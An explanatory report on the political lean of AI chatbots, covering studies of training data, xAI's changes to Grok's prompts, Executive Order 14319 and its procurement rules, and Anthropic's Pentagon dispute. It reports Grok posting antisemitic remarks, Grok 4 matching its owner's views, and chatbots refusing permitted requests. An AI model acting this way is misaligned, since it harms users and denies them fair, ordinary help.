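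Aldahoul and colleagues also tested 43 models and found that a model's moderate average is a poor guide to its position on any single issue. Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

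The pattern by issue gives mixed hints about whether safety training causes the lean. The models were furthest left on subjects such as health care, government spending, climate and welfare, where rules against hateful or dangerous content have little obvious relevance. On immigration, where such rules could matter more, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. But compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate on ordinary party issues and liberal on civil rights and social justice, as the critics would expect.

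### What the training data contains

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six datasets used to train three open models and had other language models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
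| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, and the ratio is by far the highest in the example dialogues. But political documents are rare in every dataset, and rarer in post-training data than in pretraining data. The classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

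Ceron and colleagues then compared the balance of support and opposition in the data with each model's own stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The correlation averaged *r* = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear match. OLMo 3 was the only one of the three models with public data for every stage. Its base model already leaned the same way as the tuned versions, though more weakly.

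Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that the data caused the stances, and they did not test whether changing the data would change the model. The correlation also does not show how much each stage of training contributed. It measures whether the pattern of stances across issues matches, regardless of their strength, so *r* would stay the same if post-training doubled the strength of every stance. And because all six datasets lean the same way on nearly every issue, a tuned model that resembles its post-training data will also resemble its pretraining data.

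These findings are compatible with the comparisons of base and tuned models. Most likely, pretraining gives a model a weak and inconsistent left lean, and post-training then makes its answers more consistent and moves them further left. The critics are therefore right that post-training matters, but wrong if they think it starts from a neutral model.

### Post-training and safety training

The critique's second claim is that safety training causes the lean, but much of post-training uses ordinary instruction data that teaches a model to summarise text, answer questions or write code. OLMo 3's example dialogues cover a wide variety of language tasks, and the last stage of its training consists mainly of mathematics and coding. The ratio of 6.28 covers all the dialogues together, so it does not show whether the safety examples are more skewed than the others. An example answer about affordable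 housing could teach a left-leaning position even if nobody wrote it with safety in mind.

Preference tuning is another plausible source. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models, which score a chatbot's candidate answers during preference tuning. All three gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones on the same topics. But developers often train reward models on ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so this result does not isolate the effect of safety training either.

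A comparison from the study by Faulborn and colleagues counts mildly against the critics. GPT-4, on which OpenAI did months of safety work, scored close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left. More safety work evidently does not always produce more lean. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what safety training does by itself.

Research on international politics has reached the same impasse. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven pairs of base and tuned models on disputes between countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the model must choose which country acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and also asked which side acted less justifiably, so that a preference for the first answer would not count as bias.

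Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. The seventh, from the Chinese company Zhipu, behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspected it had already been trained on some instruction data. After Alibaba's post-training, Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western companies' models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese companies' models moved towards it. With only seven model families, this link between the direction of the shift and the maker's country could be chance (*p* = 0.125 on a simple count).

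Bladon and Bent could not tell whether example dialogues, preference tuning or safety training caused the shifts, because the companies disclose too little. They also could not tell whether a company intended the result, since training for helpfulness might change a model's view of China as a side effect. Nor could they rule out that some base models already had preferences that could be measured only after the models learned to answer questions. The same uncertainties apply to the American left-right lean. A better test would be to train the same base model with and without the safety examples, which none of these studies did.

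### Musk's attempts to correct Grok

Grok is a different kind of evidence because its owner, Elon Musk, has openly tried to remove a left lean. Musk kept finding Grok's answers too "woke" and accused it of "parroting legacy media". xAI's quickest remedy was to change the system prompt. It had begun publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after what it called an "unauthorized" change made Grok talk about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

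PolitiFact reported that over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the original Grok 4 prompt, which contains the second instruction with the condition "as long as they are well substantiated".

*The New York Times* measured the effect of such changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's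 *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The updates therefore moved Grok's answers to the left on some of the issues that matter most to critics of "woke AI".

The worst failure began late on 7 July, in the same week, when an xAI update put outdated instructions back into Grok's prompt on X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that the update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed an instruction that led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, and said the underlying model was not at fault. If that is right, the line about political incorrectness may have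 contributed little to the posts.

Musk blamed the foundation model, the large general model on which xAI builds Grok. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post, in which he also complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing and Nazi answers. He hoped the next foundation model would be much better. His diagnosis fits the finding that the training text leans left.

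Some of the corrections moved Grok towards Musk's opinions rather than towards neutrality. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised a fix by morning, and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his causes (WUSF, 2025). Grok 4 searched for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI explained that the model had inferred it should match its maker's position. To fix this, xAI added another line to the prompt: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" (Willison, 2025).

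Published prompts may also be incomplete. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers found additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests in the October 2026 midterm test, in which Grok mostly recommended Republicans.

Bladon and Bent got a similarly partial result when they told Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". Its preference for China fell by about 56% when they asked who acted more justifiably, but by only 36% when they asked who acted less justifiably. Instructions can soften a lean quickly and with little effort, but they are a poor way to remove it completely, and a careless instruction can do more damage than the lean it was meant to correct.

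### Whether the lean is a fault

Critics also worry that a left-leaning chatbot will change its users' politics. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position, but the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. They detected no effect when the models conversed normally. A conversation about one issue is a limited test of what years of daily use might do, but the experiment gives little support to the fear that a chatbot's default lean changes users' politics.

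The critics also say that the lean makes answers less true or less fair. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, accepts their causal claim and rejects this complaint. In his view, post-training does introduce the lean, and it does so because it works as intended. His argument has four steps:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
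2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and the principles behind these aims, such as inclusion and non-discrimination, are central to progressive ethics.
3. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus. Denial of climate change or of vaccines' efficacy is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict the right more often.
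4. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and demands to remove the lean are in effect demands for a less harmless or less honest model.

Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments to lower inequality and better public health, and left-leaning people to more reflective thinking. This adds little to his argument, because he judges governments by ethical theories that prioritize reducing harm and inequality. A conservative who gives more weight to liberty or order would not accept that test.

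The word "must" is too strong. Google presumably trains Gemini to avoid harm and falsehood too, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in nearly all its answers to *The Washington Post*. Evidently, a model trained to be harmless and honest can still describe a dispute without taking a side.

The study by Fulay and colleagues is the most direct test of the third step. They trained small reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts on everyday and scientific subjects with political content removed. Then they had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set. Larger models usually leaned further left.

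Hagendorff cites this as support, and suggests that the models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on issues such as climate. The results by topic do not fit that explanation well. In the models trained on facts, the strongest left lean was on labour unions, where no scientific consensus settles the political question. The lean on climate change did not differ significantly from the lean on the study's baseline topic. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues found that differences in style between true and false statements could explain the lean for only one of the four sets of facts, and they left the cause open. The experiment shows that a developer can produce a lean without any safety training, but it does not show that left-wing positions are truer.

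The death penalty shows the limits of the argument from honesty. Evidence can help establish whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict innocent people, and an honest model should report that evidence even if it weakens one side's case. But two people who agree on all of it can still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die. If a chatbot gives only the case for abolition, its developer can't defend the answer as simply true. Appealing to harmlessness doesn't settle this either, because someone must first decide how to weigh harm to the condemned against harm to victims and their families.

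Hagendorff replies that real neutrality would amount to moral relativism or indifference to harm. This is a fair objection to treating every opinion equally, and Ceron and colleagues similarly warn that requiring equal room for all views could mean making room for defences of Nazism. It is a much weaker reason to take sides on capital punishment or tax rates, on which ordinary democratic parties disagree.

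Conservatives can also challenge the second step, because the definition of harm is in dispute. Moral psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt have found that liberals rely mainly on harm and fairness in their moral judgments, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A conservative might therefore see harm in an answer that mocks a religious rite or undermines parents' authority, even if it insults no protected group. Hagendorff concedes that the companies' alignment guidelines contain no instruction to honour authority or tradition, and that this omission tilts the models' answers towards progressive morality. If the lean results from what developers chose to count as harm, they could have chosen differently, and people who hold the omitted values have reason to call the lean unfair.

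It is harder to say what developers should do about it. A model trained to be loyal would need something to be loyal to, and Qwen's preference for China shows what national loyalty might look like in a product that people use worldwide. A more modest remedy would be to train models to explain arguments from loyalty, authority and tradition as well as they explain arguments from harm and fairness, without making them adopt either set of values.

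## The 2025 executive order and how it has been applied

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. He told an AI summit that day that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). An Associated Press photo caption in The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) described the order as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. The order applies only to AI that federal agencies buy. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI works in the private market, but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

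### What the order requires

The White House's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and America's founders when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

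The order names no company, though its first example is plainly Google's Gemini. The first two examples concern images, but the binding terms cover only LLMs, defined as models that produce "natural-language responses". Agencies can decide whether to apply the same rules to other kinds of AI. An agency could therefore buy an image generator with the fault Gemini once had without automatically violating the order.

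The order treats DEI as the main threat and gives it four meanings in AI:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

Few people would defend a model that distorts facts or discriminates. The order's list of concepts is harder to apply, because a model needs those concepts to answer ordinary questions about sociology or employment law. The order also does not define how much use counts as "incorporation".

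Agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires LLMs to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in the output.

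The order's ban on encoded judgments exempts those that the user asks for or can readily see. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The exception makes the order milder than its title suggests, since a developer that openly published a slanted instruction might still comply with the ban. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays for decommissioning the model.

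Sacks credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with helping to draft the order. Sacks wrote that when colleagues asked how to define "woke", he told them "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo" (FIPA's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*). Rufo replied that he had helped to "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems" (The American Bazaar). He was apparently referring to the written principles that some companies use in post-training, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

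### Whether an absorbed lean breaks the order

Suppose a developer trains a model on a broad sample of the internet, adds no political instructions and finds that the finished chatbot leans left. The developer did not "intentionally encode" the lean, so the order's ban on intentional encoding does not apply. The truth-seeking principle does not apply either, unless the lean makes factual answers wrong. But the requirement that LLMs be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" includes no test of intent, so a strict official could rule that the model fails it. A lenient official would reply that the same sentence says a neutral tool does not "manipulate" responses, which implies intent.

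The lenient reading is more convincing because the order requires officials to account for technical limitations, and no developer has shown how to build a model with no political lean.

Real models are harder to judge, because post-training seems to strengthen a political lean that begins in pretraining. A developer might reward inclusive language and find that the model's answers on taxes have also moved left. The developer would have intended only the inclusive language. Because the order describes DEI broadly, an official could still object to that language alone, unless the developer had published its guidelines.

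The order therefore applies most clearly to slant that is both deliberate and hidden, the kind for which critics have the least evidence. Michigan Public reported that AI scholars see no proof that any company designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers. The best-documented deliberate change is xAI's rewriting of Grok's system prompt. Because xAI publishes its prompts, the order's exception for disclosed judgments might protect the company.

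### The budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In memo M-26-04, the office's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them an LLM:

1. an acceptable use policy
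2. a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
3. resources for users, such as tutorials
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more, including system prompts, the kinds of output safety filters block, and changes made to comply with state or foreign rules. It may also request the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. None of this is compulsory. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo does not bar any particular model and only requires vendors to supply information.

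Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), dated 8 May, applies the memo to that department's contracts. The memo expires two years after its issue unless OMB decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it there too. For image generators, agencies need to follow the guidance only "where practicable".

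Some critics thought the memo was too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that it relies on vendors to test themselves and sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was part of a coalition that warned OMB that buying Grok violated the neutrality requirement. The coalition cited Grok's claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust deniers' arguments, but the government kept expanding its use of the chatbot.

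Timing may explain some of this leniency, because the memo requires changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and xAI had already signed an 18-month federal contract in September 2025, at $0.42 per agency. But xAI was still an obvious case to examine for an administration that wanted to apply the neutrality principle evenly.

### The General Services Administration's clause

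The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, so its wording matters to other agencies too. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the GSA circulated drafts of an AI clause in January and March 2026, then released a third for formal public comment on 17 June.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a forbidden dogma and left out the order's exception for judgments that users can see. It also barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of their makers' discretionary policies, which would have overridden safety rules unrelated to party politics.

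GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June but tightened the neutrality terms. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, whereas "commercial efforts" had been enough before. The new draft also listed ways a model might become slanted, including fine-tuning and the selection of training data. A developer whose model had picked up a slant from its training data would have had a weaker defence under this wording, because someone always selects that data.

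Industry objected to the proposal. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called it "infeasible" because LLMs are "inherently probabilistic", according to NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban*. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and OpenAI, wanted GSA to drop the neutrality requirement. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that the software company Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the whole rule. A contractors' coalition said that companies supplying someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

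EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three allied civil-liberties groups warned that undefined standards would let an administration press developers to change their models to suit its politics. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, suggested to NOTUS that "whoever is in power" might decide what counts as truthful.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, dismissed the objection: "Sorry, but spare me." He thought contractors understood the terms perfectly well, and proposed asking whether a chatbot gives the same information as a textbook. This is a sensible description of a good answer, but it doesn't set how many bad answers in a thousand would break the contract. Thayer conceded that the question of enforcement needed more work.

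GSA conceded most of this. Its final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | "Ensure" that the LLM follows them | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
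| Ideology | Bans favouring dogmas, naming DEI | Bans favouring dogmas, without naming DEI | Drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

Tillipman responded to the revised clause with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she could not define exactly. Contractors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles.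 A developer whose model picked up a political lean unintentionally would probably not be in breach now, but an agency that disliked the test results could stop using the model.

The clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. This requirement suggests that the government does not regard guardrails mainly as a source of bias.

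GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause applies when an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying, but not to contractors' internal tools.

### The Pentagon's memo and enforcement so far

On 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's pricing and contracting chief, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders templates to "document, solicit, and enforce" the Unbiased AI Principles and reminded them that compliance was mandatory (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Each part of the department can adapt the language to the risk of a particular purchase. The same model could therefore be subject to a requirement of reasonable accuracy in a GSA contract and an explicit requirement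 of neutrality in a military one.

No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract under the order. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had not imposed any. So far the order has mostly produced paperwork, though it may also have led developers to change their models to avoid trouble, which would be much harder to detect.

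### The legal dispute

On the day of the signing, Democratic senator Ed Markey wrote to Google's parent company, urging it to fight the order as "patently unconstitutional". Markey (2025) argued that the government should not use its purchasing power to push companies towards political viewpoints.

The government's best defence is that it is acting as a customer. An agency may specify that it wants a neutral research assistant, just as it may choose one history textbook without censoring the others. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), when it upheld a law requiring the Endowment to consider "decency" in choosing which artists to fund. The Court reasoned that vague criteria matter less when the government hands out money than when it punishes people.

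Other rulings limit what the government can demand as a customer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech on public issues. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule requiring organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV. The Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

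Applied to chatbots, these cases suggest that agencies can set terms for the model they receive but cannot punish a company for its public product or its politics. But companies often sell much the same model to everyone. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told NOTUS that a developer that changes its model for the government may not want to maintain a separate one for consumers. A company can, however, give the government version its own system prompt, and GSA's March draft provided for tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A side effect on consumers is also weaker grounds for a lawsuit than a direct demand. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech.

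The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which an answer that offends the administration goes viral and officials threaten the company's contracts until it changes the model. Those officials would be penalising a viewpoint, and the vagueness of the principles makes such a threat easier to disguise as ordinary enforcement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, told NOTUS that this ambiguity was intended. GSA's retreat in October is evidence against that claim about motive.

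Some supporters accept part of the vagueness objection. In the RealClearMarkets column *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict*, Ike Brannon of the Jack Kemp Foundation calls the order's principle "hard to disagree with" but warns that defining neutrality in Washington invites politicisation. He proposes that agencies adopt open tests, such as Anthropic's 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics. If the tests were published, vendors would know what they had to pass. Selective enforcement would also be easier to spot, which is a good reason to prefer published tests to the private benchmarks that GSA's drafts allowed.

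### The conflict with Anthropic

Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in 2026, but the dispute behind the remark was about military use, not the order. In July 2025 Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic refused them on 26 February. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk.

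Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on procurement security.

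Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

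The case bears on how far to trust the order's safeguards. Under the order, a vendor accused of bias gets a reasonable time to fix the problem, but Anthropic complains in its petition that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The case can't show whether Claude leans left or whether the order is lawful.

### Investigations outside procurement

Other officials have pursued the critique without using contracts. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded records from 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech through AI. The records could have supported Andreessen's account of where the bias comes from, but the inquiry did not test chatbots' answers.

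Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected to chatbots' answers. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism had reportedly put Trump last. He suggested that this might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law. His case was weak because a ranking of presidents is an opinion the user requested, and Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to give one. Neither Jordan's inquiry nor Bailey's is known to have led to a penalty.

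NOTUS reported that in the summer of 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement for AI companies that steer their models' outputs. It warned that steering could violate the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces, even when a state law requires the steering. According to the FTC, a developer would "abuse consumer trust" by training a model to correct perceived "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. The statement would apply to products sold to the public, a market that Trump's order said the government should be hesitant to regulate.
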